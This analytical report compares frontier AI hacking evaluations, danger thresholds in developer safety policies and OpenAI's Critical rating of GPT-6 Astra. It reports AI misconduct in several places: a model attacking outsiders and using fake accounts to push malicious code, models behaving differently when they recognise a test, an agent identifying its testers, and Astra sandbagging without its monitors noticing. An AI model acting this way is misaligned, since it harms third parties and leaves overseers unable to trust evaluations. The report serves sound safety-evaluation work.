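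A model that realises a test is about its conduct may behave unusually well. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in such a test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models improved because they were better trained or because they were better at recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

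More convincing simulations would help, but agents can infer a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes, had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures and reconstructed part of its research history.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor reason to dismiss what it does, because the belief can be wrong. Anthropic found four incidents in its own cyber evaluations in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. AISI recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

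A model's ability to recognise a test is less of a problem for the hacking scores, because a CTF prompt already describes the task as an exercise. It would affect the scores if it led a model to deliberately perform below its ability, but the AISI experiments measured whether models attacked outsiders, not whether they held back on their assigned tasks.

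## Why scores for the same model differ

Even when a model follows the rules, its score can differ between reports. Testers use different tests and settings, and a single tester sometimes publishes two figures for the same model within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, are useful for studying why, because AISI and CAISI each tested both.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on four tests

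The table compares the two models and includes standard errors where the tester gave them. AISI's percentages and GPT-5.5's first result on The Last Ones come from two press accounts that agree, one from The Decoder and the other from Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tier, narrow cyber suite | AISI | 71.4% | 68.6% | GPT-5.5, by 2.8 points |
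| CTF-Archive-Diamond | CAISI | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 65.6% ± 2.8 | GPT-5.5, by 4.9 points |
| ExploitBench | CAISI | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 57.2% ± 1.1 | Mythos Preview, by 16.5 points |
| The Last Ones, first results | AISI | 2 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs | Mythos Preview, by one run |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | AISI | 3 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs, newer checkpoint | Mythos Preview, by three runs |

GPT-5.5 leads on both collections of short puzzles, while Mythos Preview leads on exploits and on the simulated network. Most of these leads are too small to trust. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the standard error of the difference is √(2.7² + 2.8²), or 3.9 points, so GPT-5.5's lead is 1.3 standard errors. On The Last Ones, even a gap of three runs in ten could easily be due to chance.

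The ExploitBench gap, by contrast, is more than ten standard errors by CAISI's own margins. It is still about two standard errors with the wider margin of 5.5 points per model that would apply to V8 flaws in general, and the comparison is more precise than that because both models attempted the same 41 flaws. The results are therefore consistent with the two models being about equally good at short puzzles and one being clearly better at writing browser exploits.

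Even so, public debate about the two models was confused. The Decoder reported in a spring headline that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, but in June Epoch AI called Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits. Epoch AI traced the disagreement to two causes. Some early comparisons used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the tests were nearly saturated. Epoch AI notes that a test can saturate well below 100% because faulty tasks make the highest scores impossible.

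### When one tester's figure changes

Four results changed between reports from the same tester, and only one of the changes came with an explanation.

| Result | Earlier figure | Later figure | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, AISI's expert tasks | 73% | 68.6% | None |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Newer checkpoint |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | None |
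| GLM-5.2, ExploitBench | 21.4% | 24% | None |

AISI published the 73% score in April and the 68.6% score weeks later, in its comparison with GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint is unlikely to explain the drop, because AISI was still reporting the first checkpoint's result on The Last Ones, three finished runs out of ten. If the expert tier had 21 tasks both times, the scores correspond to 77 and 72 successes in 105 runs. AISI runs each task five times, so replacing one task that the model always solved with one that it never solved would be enough to produce the difference. A fresh set of runs could also explain it, since chance variation would give each score an error of roughly 3 points and the difference an error of about 4.

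This change is large enough to reverse the ranking of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert tasks. Mythos Preview's April score of 73% is above GPT-5.5's 71.4%, but its later score is below GPT-5.5's.

GPT-5.5's change from two finished runs in ten to three needs even less explanation. AISI reported the second figure in May without mentioning the first. If a model finishes the range a quarter of the time, two and three are the most likely totals in ten runs. AISI may have repeated the test or rescored one run, and neither would be unusual.

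GLM-5.2's rise is harder to explain by chance. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% in its own assessment, dated 8 July, and 24% in a joint post with AISI on 23 July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the second figure as 24.4%, which makes the rise 3 points, or more than two standard errors by CAISI's margins. But the true error is probably larger, because CAISI counted every flag as a separate trial when calculating those margins.

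According to The Decoder, the joint post also put the leading American models at 76.2% on ExploitBench, well above the best score in CAISI's July assessment two weeks earlier, which was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. A more generous scoring rule would raise both the American models' score and GLM-5.2's. But the text of the post does not name the American models, and they may have been newer than those CAISI tested.

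Software bugs are another possible cause of unexplained changes. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 post from AISI's researchers, warns that agent tests rely on many pieces of software, each with its own settings, so bugs can go unnoticed in many places. A tester who fixes a bug between two reports may get a different score from the same model.

In these cases, published scores shifted by three to five percentage points, or by one run in ten, within a few weeks, even though the institutes were trying to keep their methods constant. So a lead of that size between two models from different reports is weak evidence that one is better.

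### Settings that change a score

Reports often leave out the checkpoint, the most basic setting. Epoch AI labels the two versions of Mythos Preview "early" and "April", and says that Anthropic's selected partners received the April version on 7 April. If so, AISI's first published results understated what those partners could do with the model. CAISI's July assessment identifies the model only as Mythos Preview, so its scores could be for either version.

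Safeguards can change which of two models scores higher. In CAISI's July assessment, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.4% of CTF-Archive-Diamond with system-level safeguards disabled, compared with the 32% that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 when Fireworks AI, which sells access to open-weight models, ran the public benchmark CyberGym. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of a known flaw in a program and must write code that crashes the program.

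Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 available now on Fireworks* reports that Opus 4.8 produced output the benchmark could check on only 70 of 697 tasks and scored 5.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 678 tasks. Built-in safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 from completing the tasks at all.

Fireworks AI has an obvious interest in this result, and some of Opus 4.8's 627 missing answers may have had other causes. If each success counts as one point, a score of 5.9% on 697 tasks means Opus 4.8 succeeded on about 41. That is about 59% of the 70 tasks where it submitted anything, although those may have been the easier ones. The 5.9% score is useful to a customer choosing a model for security work, but it is almost no guide to how well Opus 4.8 can hack.

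A model's score depends partly on how testers handle refusals and word their tasks. CAISI left trained-in refusals active in every model. AISI retried the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused, and would have reported a lower score if it had counted each first refusal as a failure. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in a separate check, even though a working exploit would be more useful to an attacker. A model could therefore refuse a task when the prompt sounds threatening but complete it when the prompt is neutral.

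The scaffold also sets how many answers a model may submit. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing repeated answers and counting the best one, rather than the first, added about 10 points on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and 17 points on a set of expert-level questions. The effect is probably smaller for capture-the-flag tasks, since a flag is usually recognisable when a model finds it, but the experiment didn't include hacking tasks.

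Small changes in how testers prompt a model can change its score. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without this prompt. CAISI reports no similar experiment for its hacking tests, which involve far more choices than the format of an answer.

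Open-weight models add a further difficulty because the tester has to decide how to run them. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services but hosted GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers. It used a version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory the parameters need but rounds them more coarsely, which can make the model slightly worse. CAISI chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve the same one to its users.

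That is a sensible choice for measuring what customers get, but an attacker with enough hardware could run the more precise version. Hosting can also limit which tests are possible. In July, AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They published the results four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights.

### The unit of the budget

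Testers limit runs in different units, and converting between them takes some guesswork. AISI lists caps on turns, tokens, time and spending. To compare published limits, McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate from their own runs that 250 turns on one software benchmark equalled about 16 million tokens, and that 3.3 hours on another equalled about 7.3 million.

Even two limits in tokens may not measure the same thing. AISI counts every token a model reads or writes, including old parts of the transcript that it reads again at each turn. CAISI uses weighted tokens:

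weighted tokens = output + 0.23 · unique input + 0.02 · total input

Output is the text the model writes. Unique input counts each input token only once, and total input counts it every time the model reads it. Reading a token for the first time costs a quarter as much as writing one, and each later reading costs a fiftieth as much.

Suppose that a run has 200,000 output tokens, 1 million unique input tokens and 20 million total input tokens. Its weighted count is

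200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000

which is within the cap of 1 million that CAISI set for CTF-Archive-Diamond. By AISI's method, the same run comes to 20.2 million tokens, about eight times the cap of 2.5 million that AISI uses for its time horizons.

CAISI's limit thus looks like the tighter one but is really much looser. In a run where every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, 250 of them written by the model, the weighted count after *n* turns is about

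480*n* + 10*n*²

and it reaches 1 million after roughly 290 turns, when the model has processed about 43 million tokens. AISI's lower cap would stop the same run after 70 turns, and its upper cap of 50 million would stop it after about 315. This assumes that the scaffold never shortens the transcript, and summaries would change all three numbers. But for a long run of this kind, CAISI's "1 million" is close to AISI's "50 million".

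Weighted token counts are closer to what a run costs, because developers charge more for output than for input, and much less for input their servers have already stored. How closely the weights match prices varies by model. At the prices CAISI listed in May, GPT-5.4 mini's new input cost 17% as much as its output and its stored input 1.7%, fairly close to CAISI's weights. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 50% and 0.4%.

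The choice of unit can also favour one style of working over another. A model that reasons at length in a few turns does better under AISI's count, while one that takes many brief steps does better under CAISI's. For example, a run with 600,000 output tokens, 1 million unique input tokens and 9 million total input tokens has a weighted count of 1.01 million. CAISI would stop this run just before the end, although it processed less than half as many tokens as the first example.

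CAISI limits how much models can do in its two hacking tests, but it measures the limit in weighted tokens for CTF-Archive-Diamond and in messages for ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 led on the first test and Mythos Preview on the second. Part of that reversal could come from the different limits rather than the skills tested, but readers can't tell how much from CAISI's published scores.

### Developers' figures and independent ones

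Developers choose which tests to report, and this choice can change a model's apparent lag behind the leading models by months. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and appeared about two months behind, compared with eight months on CAISI's tests.

CAISI's own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 contain both pictures.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
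| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32%, estimated from part of the test | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |

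DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests but lower on all four of the others. A report that included only the first five rows of the table would have been accurate but shown no lag behind Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's own report did not include the last three tests in the table, where the gaps are widest. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek hid bad results, since PortBench is private and CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond itself. But the omission made DeepSeek's figures a poor guide to the model's hacking ability.

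CAISI's less favorable result is credible partly because it fixed its tests in advance and gave all the models the same scaffold and budgets. It followed the developer's recommended settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it got the same result on GPQA-Diamond that DeepSeek had published. A different result would have suggested a fault in how CAISI hosted the model. For GLM-5.2, CAISI repeated two published results, partly to check that the 8-bit version was not noticeably worse.

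The reproduction check is useful but can miss some faults. GLM-5.2's score on GPQA-Diamond had a standard error of 2 points, so a real loss of three or four points could have gone unnoticed. Because the test is multiple-choice, it also would not reveal a fault that appears only when a model uses tools over hundreds of turns, such as a badly formatted command or the loss of reasoning from earlier steps, and hacking tests depend on such long tool use.

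Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no developer results to compare with its own. Z.ai did publish scores for the next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that it had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by having it practise on cyber tasks.

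The CyberGym lead is the less reliable of the two results. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague and its instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw it was given. If Z.ai tested the American models through their ordinary public services, filters may also have blocked some of their runs, as Fireworks AI found. GLM-5.3's place behind both models on the less saturated test is more believable, and it agrees with independent findings that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

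Scores also differ because developers run and score tests in their own ways. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs each CTF task 16 times and reports the chance that a random 12 of those runs include at least one success. A model that solves a task in one of the 16 runs has an average success rate of 6% but scores 75% by this method. With two successes, the figures are 12.5% and 95%. OpenAI also rebuilt the test between its o3 and GPT-5 models, and Epoch AI treats the results before and after as two separate benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 web applications and withholds the description of the flaw, so its scores can't be compared with those of a tester who uses all 40 or supplies the description.

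Figures from different developers can be comparable when they come from the same test, scored the same way. One example is CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Meta reported 0% for its Muse Spark model, and Google reported 0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that these figures are comparable across companies.

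## How developers turn test results into danger levels

Each developer sets capability thresholds in its own safety policy and decides for itself whether a model has reached them. Two developers may therefore treat their models differently even where their scores can be compared, as on CyScenarioBench.

### The cyber levels in three policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) include thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) does not. The table paraphrases these versions, which are the latest.

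| Developer | Cyber level | What puts a model there | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | It removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | It builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, critical, real systems with no human help, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal alone | Safeguards during development as well, and no further development until OpenAI has specified them |
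| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Tighter security for the model's weights, and a reviewed argument for safety before release |
| Anthropic | None | – | – |

OpenAI reserves both of its levels, High and Critical, for abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model would make familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent, while a Critical model could create an unprecedented threat.

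To assign a model a danger level, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score, chosen in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a given level. OpenAI can then add slower tests, such as expert-led attacks or evaluations by outsiders. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffold available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and recommends a level and safeguards. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees management's decisions.

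Google's definition is much less specific. It is based on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker compared with a world without generative AI, and doesn't specify a type of target or how independently of human help the model must work. Google also sets an alert threshold, which a model is meant to reach before the danger level itself. When a model passes the alert threshold, Google studies it more closely and draws up a response. If the model still looks far from the danger level and its risks look acceptable, the response may simply be to raise the alert threshold.

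For a model that does reach the level, Google recommends a moderately high standard of security for the weights. It argues that a stricter standard isn't worth the lost innovation, because defenders can automate their work too and society can adapt. Google leaves the release decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new governance section thin and the outside accountability limited. That seems fair, since the section is a single paragraph.

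Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and one for the automation of research. Anthropic says it covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a Californian law and which has a tiered system for rating models. Anthropic also sorts individual requests. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that, for its Fable 5 model, the company divides cyber activity into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and that its safeguards respond differently to each.

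Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions. They base these decisions on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic admits that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### From a laboratory score to harm in the world

The thresholds describe what a model could do outside the laboratory, which no test measures directly. A tester can count how many of 41 old browser flaws a model exploits, but can't responsibly have it attack many real power stations and banks to see how many it breaks into.

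Google's wording widens the gap further, because expected harm depends on people as well as on the model. In a very simple calculation, suppose that attackers make *N* attempts a year, each successful attack does damage *D*, and a model raises the chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Then

added harm = *N* · (*p*₁ − *p*₀) · *D*

If the model raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%, and attackers make 100,000 attempts at targets worth $1 million each, the added harm is $2 billion a year. With targets worth $100 million each, it is $200 billion. A hacking test gives some information about the chance of success with the model (*p*₁), under laboratory conditions, but almost none about the number of attempts (*N*) or the damage from each success (*D*), so two careful people could use the same test result and place the model on opposite sides of the threshold.

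In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues tried to spell out the missing steps in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which proposes a template for a cyber safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers have long used them for dangerous installations. The template's main claim is that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm by hacking.

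To support the claim, the developer first lists risk models, which are specific accounts of who might attack what and how the AI would help. For each risk model, it chooses proxy tasks, which the AI should be able to do if it could give that help. It then describes the test conditions and gives the results.

Suppose a developer worries that a criminal with little training could use its model to break into a hospital. As a proxy, the developer could test the model on a cyber range with weaker defences than a hospital's. If the model fails there, even with good tools and a large token budget, it would probably fail at the hospital too. A critic can then challenge a specific step in this reasoning, for example by arguing that the developer overlooked another kind of attacker, that the range was harder than the hospital in some way, or that the testers gave the model a poor scaffold.

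Failure at an easy task is evidence that a model is safe, but success at the same task doesn't prove that it is dangerous. The template is therefore most useful for weak models and no longer suits the leading ones. A developer can hardly argue that its model is incapable when the model solves AISI's hardest range in every completed run.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind in March 2025, starts from real attacks instead. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded cases in which AI had played some part in actual or attempted cyberattacks. From these they identified seven typical attack chains, the sequences of stages an attacker goes through, from studying the target to stealing data or doing damage. They looked for the stages that take the most resources and asked where AI could reduce the resources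 needed. They also produced 50 test challenges covering different stages.

How much a model helps an attacker depends on which stage of the attack it speeds up. In an invented example, an attack takes ten days of studying the target, 60 days of writing an exploit and 30 days of avoiding detection, or 100 days in all. A model that does the first stage ten times as fast cuts the total to 91 days, while one that speeds up exploit writing by the same factor cuts it to 46. The two models might get equal scores on tests of their own specialities, but the second would help the attacker far more. With the second model, avoiding detection would become the longest stage, so testers would then have to focus on it.

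The attack-chain method gives developers a reason to treat some tests as more important than others. But someone still has to use judgement to estimate how many more attacks would happen if each took half the time.

Developers have since adopted the general idea of a written argument more than the details of either proposal. Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached its cyber level. OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around risk reports, according to the version history from Anthropic (2026). The company now asks for "a strong argument" that risks are low, in place of fixed safety levels. Developers used to argue that their models could not do serious harm. Because models have improved, developers now have to argue that safeguards will prevent the strongest ones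 from doing it. Hacking scores from tests without safeguards are not evidence for that argument.

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names cyber as a key risk, but setting and testing thresholds for it can be difficult, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

### How GPT-6 Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's models had been at the High level since February 2026. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments.

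"Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached". In the terms of the safety-case template, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the ability, but it had not yet established that Astra had it. Acting before it had proof was the cautious choice, since collecting that proof took more than three weeks. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September and released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no earlier model had posed a critical risk under the framework.

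A model is Critical if it meets either criterion in the table. OpenAI did not say outright which one Astra met, but it summarised the finding as an ability to discover and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which corresponds to the criterion about zero-days. It gave four main pieces of evidence: the perfect score on ExploitBench, the results on 20 newer flaws in the same browser component, the expert-led attack on a hardened browser, and the expert-led attack on a hardened operating system.

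The expert-led attacks fit the zero-day criterion best, because Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in real, hardened products largely by itself.

The weak point is the word "many". Two products are not many, and OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of other hardened targets Astra attempted, if any. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests covered far more targets, but Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened one. On a strict reading, OpenAI showed that Astra could break into some hardened systems and inferred that it could break into many. The inference is reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use, so a model that can break into them can probably break into many other systems.

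The benchmark scores are weaker evidence for the rating. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, lists Astra's scores as 39.0% on the newer browser flaws, 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The gap between the first two scores may partly reflect different scoring, because OpenAI reports rates of code execution on the newer flaws and pooled flags on ExploitBench. Even so, if OpenAI had defined Critical as a score of 50% on a test of browser exploits, Astra would have reached it on ExploitBench but not on the newer flaws.

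Outsiders can't check the decision in full. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the names of the hardened products and the details of the flaws, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But its two announcements also leave out the indicative thresholds, which could be published without endangering anyone. Without them, readers don't know what score would have pointed to Critical or how far Astra exceeded it.

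### What AISI's December result adds

The September evidence was less relevant to the other criterion, which concerns whole attacks from a broad goal. Irregular did find that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. But the clearest evidence came three months later, when both Astra models took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, in every run they completed. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating.

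This is valuable support because AISI is independent of OpenAI and used a different kind of test. The test had no planted attack route, so the Astra models had to work out their own, which is close to the wording of the criterion.

How close the result comes depends on what "hardened" means. Nobody was watching the network, a router mistake gave the models a head start, and AISI had switched off some of Windows' protections. If a hardened target must have a security team, this network wasn't one. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a rating of only High, which OpenAI defines by attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed on the same network every time.

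AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Its finding therefore supports OpenAI's judgement of how capable the Astra models are, but is not evidence for or against the company's judgement that the safeguards made Astra safe enough to release.

### What the rating changed

OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. The new rules included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. Automated monitors would also scan the model's reasoning during training and testing and alert staff to risky actions.

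Some of the delays had begun before the announcement. OpenAI says it stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July. It delayed a large training run for future versions of the model until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued.

The framework appears to require more. For a model at Critical, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI may have satisfied this clause, because it confirmed that the model was at Critical only after it had strengthened the safeguards. But outsiders can't check those safeguards against a Critical standard, because the framework doesn't contain one. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal requirements,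 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. Its September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

At release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop a task. Axios noted that the monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

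OpenAI then had to judge whether these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and here too a test result has to stand in for harm in the world. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would get past the refusals at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The real figure could be much lower or higher. The attempts are not independent, and OpenAI designed the prompts to be unusually hard to refuse. An attacker would also have to get past filters and account monitoring. The calculation shows only that a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee a low risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how confident OpenAI must be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a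 commitment".

Future ratings may be harder to trust than this one. In the system card, OpenAI reports that when testers tell Astra to underperform on a test, it can do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported that Astra did this on its own in the cyber tests, and hidden ability would only have strengthened the case for rating it Critical. But if a later model scores low, its developer will need to show that the model did not underperform deliberately before concluding that it is below a threshold. Under the framework, the developer can address this with better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

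### Similar models under different policies

Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, the best available comparison, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same score in October. OpenAI rates Astra Critical, while Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber levels and so gives Opus 5.5 no equivalent rating. The difference between the two policies therefore does not show that Astra is more dangerous than Opus 5.5.

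A developer's danger label is a poor guide to how carefully it handles a model. SecurityWeek reported that GPT-5.6 Sol matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI rated Sol High and released it in July. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview, but in April it gave the model only to selected partners. The model without a level therefore had tighter restrictions, at least at first. Timing partly explains the difference, because Mythos Preview's abilities were new in April and less unusual by July.

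Google has a single cyber level, so its scale could not distinguish Sol from Astra if both were above the threshold. OpenAI rates them at different levels, and Astra's much better results on Sandbox Bench and Zero Energy show that the difference is real.

OpenAI's High level also differs from Google's cyber uplift level 1 because OpenAI mainly considers what a model can automate, while Google considers how much harm it would add. A model that automatically finds and exploits flaws in cheap home routers might qualify as High because it automates the discovery of useful flaws, but Google could decide that the extra harm was not severe. Google could place a model at level 1 if it can't finish an attack alone but makes a team of expert hackers ten times as productive, because of the harm the team might do. That model would not meet either of OpenAI's Critical criteria, which both require it to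 work without human guidance. OpenAI might still call it High, since it lists automation only as an example of how a model can remove a bottleneck.

The consequences of reaching a danger level also differ. OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before it uses a High model widely inside the company. Google requires its safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders. Either company's level could therefore bring stricter rules, depending on where the developer planned to use the model.

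### The case for separate thresholds and for common ones

Developers have some good reasons to set their own thresholds. They know their models, customers and safeguards better than anyone else. A developer of open-weight models can't cut off abusive users, so it may need to act at a lower level of capability than a developer of closed models. Separate policies also let companies learn from one another. OpenAI, for example, took the idea for its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards from Anthropic's policy.

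A common threshold could also go out of date quickly. If regulators had tied one to a particular ExploitBench score in the spring of 2026, when no model was close to a perfect result, they would have had to replace it by September. A threshold described in words lasts longer, but two companies can interpret the same words differently. Anthropic acknowledges that its own approach has this drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

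The argument for common thresholds is that attackers can choose among models, so strong safeguards on one achieve little if an equally capable model has weak ones. Google concedes that its recommended protections will have limited value unless the whole field adopts them. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules and for public institutions that can test models before release. All three companies publicly agree that separate policies are not enough, although each still applies its own.

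Common thresholds would also reduce a conflict of interest. Developers rate their own models, and a higher rating brings them expense and delay. OpenAI ruled against its own commercial interest in its handling of Astra, but other companies might not, and OpenAI might not do so again with a competitor close behind.

That last worry is practical, because the policies let developers take rivals' models into account. Since 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported that the change divided safety experts. If OpenAI makes such an adjustment, it must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google may also consider what other public models can do. Anthropic requires approval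 from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when an argument about competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

These clauses weaken the case for purely separate thresholds, because a company can't apply them without comparing its model with a competitor's. To relax its safeguards in response to Opus 5.5, for instance, OpenAI would first have to decide whether Opus 5.5 was High or Critical. It would be rating Anthropic's model on a scale that Anthropic does not use, probably without access to a version free of safeguards. A shared definition of the levels, applied by an outside body, would make that judgement more reliable, and each developer could still choose its own safeguards.

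## Joint tests and common standards

Common danger levels would need scores that mean the same thing whoever measures them. Joint testing is one way to get such scores. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and AISI lists two joint tests from that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

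### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of it a week later. They tested it on ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 browser flaws that CAISI had just used on GLM-5.2, and on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The table gives CAISI's published results, with The Decoder's figure for the leading models' ExploitBench score.

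| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Finished runs on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

A score of 32% is an average of about five of the 16 flags per flaw. A model that triggered every flaw but never gained control over memory would earn exactly five per flaw, or 31%. K3's score is therefore what one would expect from a model that can usually trigger a flaw but can seldom use it to control memory.

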